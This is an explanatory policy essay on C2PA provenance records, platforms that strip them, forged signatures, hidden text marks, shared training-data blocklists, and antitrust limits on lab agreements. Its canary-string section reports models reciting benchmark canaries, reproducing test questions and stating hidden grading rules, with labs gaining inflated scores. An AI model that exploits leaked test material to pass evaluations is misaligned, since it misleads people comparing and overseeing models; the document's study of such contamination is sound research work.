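Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera writes several statements, called assertions. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, these might include details of the camera and a thumbnail of the picture. Every record must also list the actions taken, in this case "created", and contain a hash of the picture.

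A hash is a short number computed from a file's contents, typically 256 bits long however large the file is. The same contents always give the same hash, but changing a single pixel in a picture gives a completely different one. Constructing a second picture with the same hash is meant to be practically impossible. C2PA leaves the part of the file that holds the record out of the calculation, because a record can't contain a hash of itself.

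The camera combines the assertions into a "claim" and signs it with a private key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate in the record identifies the owner of the public key. Certificates expire, so the record also needs a time stamp from a trusted service, which proves that the record existed while the certificate was valid. A photographer with no internet connection can add the stamp later if the certificate hasn't expired by then (C2PA, 2025).

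At the newspaper, a picture editor uses an AI tool to remove a lens reflection. The edited picture no longer matches the camera's hash, so the editing software writes a new record with a new hash. The software checks the camera's record and stores it inside the new one as an "ingredient", along with the result of the check. It adds the edit to the list of actions and declares the use of AI, and it can store the editor's prompt as another ingredient. Then it signs the new claim with its own certificate.

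Neither the photographer nor the editor has signed anything so far. Only approved hardware and software can sign the main record under the current rules, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. The newspaper can add a separate statement of its identity, signed with its own certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers, but it doesn't judge the quality or truth of what they publish.

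The newspaper's website probably makes copies of the picture for different screen sizes, and each copy needs its own record because each has a different hash. For now, IPTC advises publishers to remove all earlier records and write a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This "clean slate stamping" keeps sensitive details such as locations out of public view, but it also removes the camera's signature. The reader then has to trust the newspaper that a camera took the picture, and learns of the AI edit only if the newspaper mentions it.

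A reader can load the published picture into a checker such as IPTC's Origin Verify, which recomputes the hash, tests the signature and traces the certificate back to the authority that issued it. That authority has to be on a list that C2PA maintains, according to *Trust lists*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded in 2019 to promote provenance technology. *ValidationState*, a page of software documentation, calls a record "valid" if it is well formed and intact, and "trusted" if its certificate also leads back to a listed authority. Anyone can make their own certificate and produce a valid record, so only a trusted record is good evidence of who signed it.

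A trusted record shows that a particular camera or program signed these statements and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the statements are true, as C2PA itself says. The photographer could have staged the scene or photographed a screen, and the newspaper could print a genuine picture of an old flood with a false caption. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check that the camera was pointed at a three-dimensional subject, which helps detect a photographed screen but not a staged scene or a false caption.

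### Who runs the standard

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, according to C2PA's news archive. IPTC's list from early July 2026 also includes Sony and the advertising group Publicis but no longer includes Arm or Intel. TikTok joined later that month, as C2PA (2026) announced. More than 400 other organisations are members, and anyone can use the standard without joining.

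C2PA is much closer than SynthID to the self-governed commons that Ostrom studied. Rival labs help write its rules, which are public, and no single company can withdraw the technology from the others.

A company could once get onto C2PA's interim trust list by doing little more than emailing in its certificate, according to Kaptur, a site that covers the imaging industry. C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025 and froze the interim list on January 1, 2026. Makers of cameras and software now sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their products meet the requirements. The resulting certificate states the product's security level, so a checker can treat a well-protected camera differently from a simple web tool. Files signed under the interim list still count as valid under the old rules.

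The programme checks products that write or verify records. It doesn't require members to use the standard everywhere or to keep other companies' records intact. In March 2026, Indicator found that Meta, a steering committee member, didn't seem to add C2PA records to images and videos from meta.ai.

C2PA is also seeking approval from ISO, the international standards organisation. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* is a draft based on the C2PA specification, and in early 2025 it reached the stage at which ISO's members vote and comment. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* records a "No" vote from an information-science association that was consulted, although the association's comments were mild and it asked the drafters to check the versions of other standards they cited. C2PA has since released versions 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 of its specification, so an ISO text could be out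 of date when it appears.

### Who uses it

| | Use of C2PA | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Some Sony, Canon, Leica and Nikon models sign photographs | Mostly high-end models; Leica and Nikon use older versions of the standard |
| Phones | Google's Pixel phones support it; Samsung's Galaxy S25 signs images edited with AI | Most phones in use are older or from other makers |
| AI developers | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Adobe sign AI-generated media | Coverage varies by product |
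| Platforms | LinkedIn shows records; TikTok and YouTube use them for labels | Platforms often remove the record from the file |
| News | France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast | No live broadcasts yet |

*Adoption in mid-2026, mostly from IPTC's list.*

Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a UK trial on official content in October 2026. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but that figure doesn't measure the share of pictures that still carry a record when someone sees them.

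### What platforms do with the records

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The disclosure used the phrase "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

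The Post tested one clip, but Indicator found similar results in a larger audit the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

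Some of the failures came from incompatible metadata. Meta AI declared its images as AI-generated in an older metadata field. When IPTC looked into the March results, it found that Instagram recognised some of these declarations but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. Pinterest picked up OpenAI's C2PA records but missed Google's, even though both companies use the same standard and vocabulary. These faults look fairly easy to fix. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will.

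Indicator measured labels, but a platform can label a post correctly and still delete the record. LinkedIn shows a "cr" pin that opens a summary of the record, but removes the record itself from the image file it serves. As a result, nobody can check the LinkedIn copy independently, and a crawler that collects the file doesn't get the record.

### Why a missing record says so little

Records disappear in ordinary use. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept a video's record, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without one. Screenshots and format changes also remove the record. Most files never had a record, because people made them with older devices or with software that doesn't support the standard.

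Suppose 300 of every 1,000 pictures on a platform are AI-generated, and 180 of those had a record when they left the lab. The platform removes 95% of records, so only 9 pictures still have one. If no cameras sign their photographs, the other 991 pictures lack a record, and 291 of them are AI-generated. A missing record therefore barely changes the chance that a picture is AI-generated, from 30% to 29%.

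With better coverage, a missing record would be useful evidence, but what it indicated would depend on which pictures were being signed. If the platform kept 95% of the AI records, only 16% of the pictures without a record would be AI-generated, so a missing record would suggest a real photograph. If instead 90% of the real photographs had camera records and no AI pictures had any, 81% of the pictures without a record would be AI-generated. IPTC hopes for something like this second case, where a missing record is enough to make people cautious. Until then, most of the pictures people doubt for lacking a record will be genuine.

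### False records

In September 2025, Nikon owner Adam Horshack found that a flaw in the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode let the camera sign images it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended the signing service, which stopped more owners from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then obtained a valid Nikon signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

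Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation works only if each checker looks for revoked certificates, and heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites kept accepting the forged pictures. Honest photographers also lost the use of their certificates.

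The conformance programme hasn't ended such problems. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image that passed verification as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the programme's highest current security rating. He argues that some of the weaknesses are in the phones' hardware and can't realistically be patched.

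For AI labs, lost records are a far bigger problem than forged ones. A dog walker who illustrates her website with an AI-generated picture has no reason to break into a phone to disguise it. One false picture can do serious harm in a court or a newsroom, but a few thousand would barely change a training set of billions of images.

Apple has built a separate system, partly because of these weaknesses. Apple (2026) objects that C2PA devices attach the record after capture, so a fault anywhere in the later processing can corrupt it unnoticed. Its Reference Image mode, on the iPhone 18 Pro, signs the pixels in the camera sensor and turns them into a finished picture on Apple's secure servers. Apple has an obvious interest in favouring its own system. Developers quoted by InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) replied that someone could still photograph a screen. Checkers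 and crawlers also now have two kinds of record to look for.

### Photographers who need to stay anonymous

Activists wanted signed photographs long before image generators worked well. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights organisation WITNESS and its partners began building tools for this about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. But a record that reveals who or where a photographer is may put them in danger.

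World Privacy Forum, a research group, notes that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. C2PA responds that signing is optional and that users can redact sensitive parts of a record. But World Privacy Forum says a particular product could override these safeguards, and IPTC concedes that many tools don't yet support redaction properly. Signing would also stop being optional in practice if readers came to distrust everything unsigned, as IPTC hopes they will.

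IPTC advises the photographer to prove their identity privately to a news organisation, which then removes the original record and adds its own signature to the picture. It quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz, who says that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. IPTC's advice is reasonable for a freelancer with a contact at a large agency, but it doesn't help a protester whom no newsroom knows. Apple disputes that the trade-off is so strict. It says outsiders can't tell whether two of its reference images came from the same phone, and that it can revoke a fraudulent one without exposing the photographer. InfoQ's developers objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

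### Using the records to clean training data

C2PA's explainer lists a use close to this one among the needs that the standard should meet: quality data for "indexer / platform content decisions". Labs also wouldn't need access to rivals' detectors, because any lab can read any other lab's records. If one computer can check 1,000 files a second, it can check a billion in about 12 days. Outsiders can't check that many files with SynthID because of its daily limits.

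Whether a crawl keeps the records depends on how the developer processes it. Common Crawl's raw captures save what the server sends, so they should preserve a record in a page's code, but the plain text extracted from them omits both the code and the record. Developers also commonly shrink pictures to a standard size before training, after which a picture no longer matches the hash in its record. They would therefore have to check each record when they download the file, then store the result separately.

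Outsiders can't tell how many labs take this step. When OpenAI explained in June 2026 why it supports provenance records, it wrote about disinformation, elections and context for users, and didn't mention training data.

A developer could use the records either to discard marked AI output or to keep only work with proof of human origin. Of the same 1,000 pictures, 300 are AI-generated. If half of those still have their records, discarding them leaves 850 pictures, 18% of them AI-generated. If 5% of the 700 photographs have a camera record, keeping only those leaves 35 pictures, almost none of them AI-generated. Labs need enormous amounts of data, so discarding marked output is more useful for most purposes. But a small, clean collection could be valuable too. In the 2024 collapse experiment, mixing in 10% of the original data prevented most of the damage.

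Spammers and others who want to pass AI output off as their own will avoid or remove an AI mark. Certifying human work has the further advantage of not needing their cooperation, because it relies on people with good reason to sign, such as a photographer who wants buyers to believe her. But human work from before the standard has no signed records, and neither does most human work today.

Labs may also be unable to train on some of the best certified material. An extension from a related group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, lets publishers add a machine-readable statement that they don't permit AI training. C2PA stressed in January 2026 that its core standard contains no such statement. The European Commission is assessing the extension among other opt-out methods. A news agency careful enough to sign its photographs may well opt out too, and a lab that respected that choice couldn't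 train on them, even though they are good human data.

### Plain text

A signed record can tie a photo to the camera sensor that captured it, but nothing similar exists for writing. A newspaper can sign an article to prove that it published those words, but the signature can't show whether a reporter wrote them or pasted them from a chatbot. Certifying that a human wrote the text therefore depends on trusting the publisher's statement.

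Marking AI-generated text is more feasible, at least technically. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard describes three methods, all implemented in the software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can carry the record in its HTML, structured formats can carry it in a comment block, and plain text can carry it hidden among the words, although the EU code assumes that metadata is impossible in plain text.

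Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors" that can change how the character before them is displayed. A byte also has 256 possible values, so the C2PA method replaces each byte of the record with one selector. A reader can then copy and paste the invisible record along with the text. Attaching a 10,000-byte record to a 200-token passage, which has about 1,000 visible characters, adds 10,000 invisible ones. These take up about 40,000 bytes in the usual web encoding.

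In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that C2PA's method of embedding metadata in plain text breaks the rules for variation selectors. Unicode has already deprecated or abandoned several similar schemes, they write, because invisible characters can interfere with searching and displaying text, though they accept that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause those problems. They also expected Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, to argue that plain text should be exempt from the EU's marking duty.

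Developers can easily find the hidden record in a training crawl, because searching billions of pages for a string of variation selectors takes very little computation and doesn't require a key from anyone. But the selectors are just as easy to delete, and a website may remove them automatically when it cleans up what users submit. Someone who copies one paragraph out of five will either leave the record behind or copy it with text that no longer matches its hash. Rewording also breaks the match, whereas a watermark survives light editing. The hidden record would therefore mostly identify text that people paste whole and unedited.

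### Who pays and who benefits

A certificate costs a newspaper from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, according to IPTC, but most of the expense is building signing into its production system. Signing gives the newspaper some protection against people altering its pictures or using its name. It also gives readers better information and labs cleaner data, though neither group pays the newspaper for these benefits.

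The benefit of the newspaper's investment also depends on the companies that handle the picture afterwards. Suppose the camera, the editing software and the newspaper's website each preserve a record 95% of the time, and a social platform preserves it 5% of the time. About 4% of records would then reach someone who downloads the picture from the platform. That share would rise by 0.2 percentage points if the website preserved every record, and by 39 points if the platform preserved half of the records it received. Companies earlier in the chain gain little from further effort until the platforms preserve more records.

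IPTC tells platforms that the records help them label AI-generated content, inform users and moderate posts. A platform can get all of these benefits by reading the record when a user uploads a file. Leaving the record in the file afterwards mainly helps others, including rival labs whose crawlers collect it. Google, Meta and Microsoft each own both a large platform and AI models. If such a company logs the records at upload and then deletes them from the public copies, it can clean its own training data while its rivals cannot. Nothing suggests that any of them does this deliberately, since platforms were removing metadata to save space and protect privacy long before C2PA existed. But the advantage over rivals gives these companies less reason to stop removing it.

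The EU code requires records to be preserved when an AI system transforms a marked file, but not when a social network merely resizes one. A California law signed in October 2025 goes further by requiring large platforms to make information about AI generation or alteration "conspicuously available". Like Article 50, it binds competing companies at the same time.

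## Shared blocklists for training data

Watermarks and signed records help only if someone adds them and nobody removes them. A blocklist doesn't need the publisher's cooperation. A developer can leave out an entire site that consists mostly of AI-generated text, even if an open-weight model wrote the text and none of it carries a mark. Labs could split the work of finding such sites.

AI labs don't appear to share blocklists for training data today. No lab has announced a list of polluted sites that it shares with rivals, and the labs disclose little about their own filters. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, covers the removal of illegal content from Claude Opus 5's training data in one sentence about "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" and names no lists.

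The closest arrangement to a shared blocklist concerns copyright. Labs that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI models agree to keep their crawlers off sites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. An EU website is meant to link to the official lists. Rival labs have therefore accepted a common exclusion list in principle, but public authorities compile it and it doesn't address AI-generated text.

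### Spam and terrorist content

Email providers have shared lists of spammers since the 1990s. Spamhaus, founded in 1998, is one of the best-known suppliers. When a message arrives, the receiving mail server looks up the sender's internet address in the list, and the server's owner decides what to do with a match. Many entries start with spam traps, which are unused email addresses that were never signed up for anything, so bulk mail sent to them is almost certainly unsolicited. Analysts add some entries by hand, and software adds others, which typically expire once the spam stops. Senders can often request removal through a web form, but for the main hand-made list, the sender's internet provider has to fix the problem and make the request.

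AI-generated text has no equivalent of a spam trap, because a page's location never proves that a model wrote it. Mistakes are also harder to notice. An email sender listed by mistake gets bounced messages, often with the blocklist's name in them, while a site owner gets no notice that pages were left out of a training set.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database that direct competitors share. A member that finds a terrorist video can add a fingerprint of it to the database. Unlike the hashes in C2PA records, many of these fingerprints still match after small changes to the file. Other members compare uploads with the database and decide under their own rules whether to remove a match. Members can dispute each other's entries, but users can appeal a removal only to the platform that made it.

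The legal scholar evelyn douek called such arrangements "content cartels" in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She accepts that they help small platforms that can't afford many moderators, and that they stop banned material from moving to another platform. But she objects that outsiders can't inspect the database, so one company's mistake or contested judgement can spread across the industry and look like a consensus.

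Such mistakes can persist even within a single company. According to a 2022 decision by Meta's Oversight Board, Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to its matching system. Of the 215 users who appealed after the system removed their posts, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the system until the board took up the case.

Her critique is weaker for training blocklists, because they take nothing offline. But if every lab used the same list, a wrongly listed community would be missing from all of their new training data at once.

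### Lists behind open datasets

Developers of open datasets share site lists, mostly to remove pornography. Hugging Face begins building its FineWeb dataset by removing addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, so anyone who trains on FineWeb inherits that filter. Much of this filtering is based on lists that a university in Toulouse maintains for general internet filtering.

Shared blocklists contain errors. Penedo and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, used a list of 4.6 million domains and warned that common blocklists include popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites. One wrong entry for a blogging platform can exclude a huge number of writers. Errors can also affect some groups more than others. The C4 dataset left out any page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Because that list was public, Dodge and colleagues (2021) were able to estimate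 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that it removed 42% of documents in African American English but about 6% of those in White American English.

### Lists of AI content farms

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, keeps the best-known list of AI content farms. By March it had counted 3,006 sites, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and it was finding 300 to 500 more each month. Pangram's detector picks out candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts remove false positives. A site qualifies if AI produces a substantial portion of its content, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and readers would think human journalists wrote it. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, add a fourth condition, strong evidence that the site operates without significant human oversight.

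These conditions are about deceiving readers, so a site that openly says a chatbot writes its articles wouldn't qualify, even though, as training data, its text is just as synthetic. NewsGuard gives the full list only to organisations that ask for access, but it also sells data to AI companies, so several labs could license the same list without dealing with one another.

The list is also far from complete. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's March total for 16 languages. In a study not limited to news, the researchers He and Govindan found almost 11,000 mostly AI-generated sites in two samples of about 135,000 sites.

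Blocklist entries go out of date quickly. In September, *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Dupré, 2026) listed the sites of a company that buys struggling news outlets and turns them into AI content mills. Twelve days later, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

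Excluding those outlets' entire sites discards the archives that journalists wrote before the sale. Two thirds of the AI-dominated sites that He and Govindan found through Bing already had pages in the Internet Archive before 2023. One had belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later carried generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. On 883 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, their detector flagged 5.4% of the earlier pages and 65.3% of the later ones. Each blocklist entry should therefore include the date when the site changed, so that developers can keep the earlier pages.

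Any list that several labs adopt will also attract political attention. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Sibarium (2026) objects that NewsGuard scores China Daily more than twice as high for reliability as the American channel Newsmax. The complaint is about these ratings, which NewsGuard has offered to AI companies since February 2023, not about its list of content farms. A list that records only how a site produces its text would be easier to defend than one that also judges whether the text is true.

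### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, and the nonprofit suspected that they were meant for the crawlers that collect training data.

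In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) reported much lower rates for four chatbots, with 5% of answers repeating disinformation and 8% referring to the network. It concluded that chatbots cite these sites mainly on obscure subjects that better sources don't cover. The two studies used different prompts, and some of NewsGuard's were worded to draw out the false claim.

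A link shows only that a chatbot found the article in a live search, so these results say little about training data. They do show a second use for a shared list, which is to let chatbots skip listed sites when they search. Two 2026 reports show that the need remains. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a September audit in which NewsGuard found that 48.2% of 168 answers about elections cited a partisan site made to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. (NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it has an interest in the problem.) Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), published in October, reports that a group of fake local news sites turned up in ChatGPT's answers while Google's products avoided promoting them, so OpenAI's users didn't benefit from whatever Google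 was doing.

### Canary strings

Canary strings are a very simple form of shared exclusion list, so they are the best evidence on whether labs would honour one. A canary string is a unique code that the makers of a test put in its files so that developers can find every document containing it and drop those documents from their training data. This matters because a test measures ability only if the model hasn't seen the answers. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the practice began with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests published in 2022. Many later tests included the BIG-bench string in their own, so that developers who filtered for it would remove those tests too, even if they had never heard of them.

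The code can also show whether a developer missed something. The BIG-bench string is essentially 32 random hexadecimal digits, and the chance of guessing it is less than 1 in 10^36, so if a model can reproduce it, the training data contained it, probably many times.

Some canaries are weaker evidence. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses a 28-character code, but 22 of them are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and hyphens. Only the last six characters are hard to guess, at odds of about 1 in 17 million. The benchmark checks first for an exact copy and then for a near match, scored as 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length. A model that knew the naming pattern but got all six final characters wrong would still score 22/28, or 0.79, so the threshold for a near match must be well above that. The benchmark includes the code in both its public files and a private set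 of questions. If a model recites the code but its developer never had access to the public files, the private questions have probably leaked.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that have failed the BIG-bench test. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from Gemini 3 Pro's result that Google likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

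If a model can recite a canary string, its developer didn't remove every document containing the string, but this doesn't prove that the model saw the tests. As *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes, the string can also appear in ordinary posts, such as discussions of canaries. There is better evidence that GPT-4 saw test material. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that the base model recalled large parts of the code for four of 19 tasks, and *To the Cutoff... and Beyond* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI itself as the source for BIG-bench having been in GPT-4's training data.

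Google chose not to filter on the canary string. Dave Orr of Google replied to the canary post that the company searches for the test questions themselves. This catches questions copied into a forum without the string, which a canary filter would miss, but it works only for tests that Google thought to look for. Orr considers Google's method stronger, though he would use both if it were up to him. Using both seems right, since searching for a fixed string takes almost no compute.

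Anthropic filters out documents that contain canary strings, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. It also drops documents with five or more exact question-and-answer matches, and documents that share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test. The model could still recite the canary string. It also gave a suspicious answer to a competition problem that asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. It calculated the fraction as 27,903/32,768, whose parts add up to 60,671, but gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic found that reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers had stayed in the training data. It now asks people to attach canaries to tests and to models' answers.

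Other developers seem to do much worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave models solved examples from a test and let them keep writing after answering a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the coding test HumanEval and 35% of GPQA, a science test whose files include a canary. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points, so a developer can keep most tests out of its training data.

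The same paper found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden grading rules on nine of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work that, according to Anthropic, embeds canaries. The previous model did so on one task. Developers may have collected copies of the tasks without the canary, so these results don't prove that anyone ignored it.

Canaries are easy to find, and the owner of every marked file wants it excluded. Labs still filter for them unevenly, partly because a lab that lets test questions through gets a higher score, which misleads people who compare models. Labs would have more reason to apply a shared list of AI-generated sites, because it would give them cleaner data. But they would have less reason to contribute to it honestly, and other members couldn't easily check whether they did. To test whether labs exclude the listed sites, the list's managers could set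 up decoy sites with unique codes, list them, and later ask each model for the codes. But a model rarely memorises text it has seen only once or twice, so its failure to produce the codes would be weak evidence that the lab had excluded the sites.

### How many entries would be wrong

Suppose 100,000 of a million sites are mostly AI text. A detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900,000. It lists 95,000 sites correctly and 18,000 wrongly, so about 16% of the list is wrong.

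For a lab, this is a very good filter. Removing the listed sites leaves 887,000, of which 5,000 are mostly AI text. The AI share falls from 10% to 0.6%, and the lab loses only 2% of the human-written sites, so it has little reason to spend more on accuracy. The publishers of the 18,000 human-written sites on the list have more reason to want it accurate.

| How the list is made | Rightly listed | Wrongly listed | Share of list in error |
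|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95,000 | 18,000 | 16% |
| Detector alone, with only 10,000 AI sites | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |
| Detector, then human review | 90,250 | 1,800 | 2% |
| He and Govindan's error rates | 98,000 | 1,080 | 1% |

*A million sites, of which 100,000 are mostly AI text except in the second row. The third row assumes that reviewers clear 90% of the wrong entries and 5% of the right ones.*

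Human review would be affordable. At ten minutes per site, checking 113,000 sites would take about 19,000 hours, or 11 people working for a year. People might not do it well, because they can't reliably tell whether a model wrote something, but NewsGuard's reviewers can also look for clues such as leftover chatbot error messages.

The error rates in the last row came from older AI text and don't hold for the newest models. The method also wrongly classified a site hosting the Bible as AI-generated, because language models have practically memorised the Bible and can easily predict its text.

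When labs share a list, they all repeat its mistakes. If four labs each independently and wrongly excluded a random 2% of 900,000 human-written sites, probably no site would be excluded by all four. If they shared one list with the same error rate, all 18,000 wrongly excluded sites would be missing from every lab's data. Real detectors tend to make similar mistakes, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but a wrongly flagged site would still be more likely to reach at least one training set if the labs filtered separately.

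### Appeals, liability and small publishers

If the dog walker wrote her own page and it is among the 18,000 wrongly listed sites, she would need a way to find out, such as a public lookup page. Operators of content farms would use the same page to see which of their sites had been caught, and they would appeal too. If a tenth of each group appealed, 9,500 appeals would come from rightly listed sites and 1,800 from wrongly listed ones. Reviewers would be tempted to reject appeals quickly because 84% of them would deserve to fail.

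A publisher who disputes a listing would have trouble proving her case. An archived copy of her site from before 2022 would be good evidence, but a new business won't have one. Removing entries automatically after about a year, unless a fresh check confirms them, would help publishers who never learn that they are listed.

Being left out of training data probably does a site's owner very little harm, and some publishers choose it. The danger is that other companies will use the same blocklist. NewsGuard already supplies its list of content farms to advertising platforms, and the owner could lose customers if a search engine or chatbot hid listed sites.

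Publishers on a shared blocklist might sue. The marketing company e360 sued Spamhaus in Illinois for listing it and won a default judgment of $11.7 million in 2006, after Spamhaus stopped defending itself. A court later cut the damages to $27,002, and an appeals court cut them to three dollars in 2011 because e360 hadn't adequately proved its losses. A small publisher would find it at least as hard to prove how much money it lost by being excluded from training data. US law also protects companies that filter objectionable material in good faith, but a federal appeals court held in 2019, in a dispute between the security companies Enigma and Malwarebytes, that this protection doesn't cover blocking a competitor for anticompetitive reasons. Labs that agreed to exclude the same sites could also face boycott claims like those X brought over the advertisers' group GARM.

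### Large networks and small sites

A blocklist works best when each entry removes a lot of text. The 18 sites that He and Govindan traced to one advertising account averaged about 16,000 posts each. Finding one site can also lead to many others, because shared advertising accounts or site designs can connect an operator's sites. Jordaan reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of the AI news sites Manach has tracked. Such links don't prove on their own that a site is mostly AI-generated, since more than a quarter of the groups that He and Govindan connected through advertising or sales accounts also contained sites that weren't.

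Most of the growth in AI text is on small sites with few links. Visokay and colleagues found a median of only 9 to 28 pages per site in the two least central tiers. A blocklist entry for such a site takes as much work to check as one for a content farm, but removes perhaps a dozen pages, some of which the owner may have written without AI. Often there isn't enough text to judge. He and Govindan started with about 1.3 million randomly chosen Common Crawl sites, and only 9% had the 15 suitable pages that their method requires. A developer would have to test the rest page by page, with higher error rates.

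Labs also have a reason to keep a good filter to themselves. Suppose a filter costs 10 units to build and is worth 20 to a lab, minus 5 for each of its three rivals that has an equally good one. A lab that is alone in having the filter gains 10. If all four share it and split the cost, each gains only 2.5, so the lab that is ahead won't want to share. But if the rivals would build equally good filters anyway, each lab would lose 5 by paying for its own, so all four do better by sharing.

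Keeping a blocklist secret also has practical advantages. Spammers can't easily test their pages against it, and publishers can't sue over a listing they don't know about. Email filtering developed in a similar way, with the largest providers relying heavily on private filters and many smaller ones depending on shared lists.

Lists of coordinated networks are the easiest for labs to share. Journalists and researchers already publish many of the names, so a lab reveals little by contributing its own. Each operator runs dozens of sites, so a small team could check the entries by hand. Such a list would have caught the Pravda network, but it would do almost nothing about the millions of small sites.

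## Antitrust law and agreements between labs

In the four-lab game, every lab can gain if all four agree to mark their text. A court might see the same deal as four competitors agreeing to withdraw a product, unmarked text, that some of their customers prefer. Its legality would depend on what the labs agreed to do and how much freedom each kept.

### How US law judges agreements between competitors

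Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements. If Google and OpenAI each decide on their own to mark text worldwide because Anthropic does, they haven't broken the law, even if they watch each other closely.

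Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se". These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers and, usually, limit output. A plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants can't argue that it did some good.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits. Under *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market. Most rule-of-reason cases fail at this step. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants can respond by showing a benefit to competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

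Safety is a poor defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price when bidding for work, and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions. This is a problem for labs, because the commons argument for marking is that competition leads them to mark too little.

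Losing is expensive. Private plaintiffs recover three times their damages, and each participant can be liable for the harm that all of them caused.

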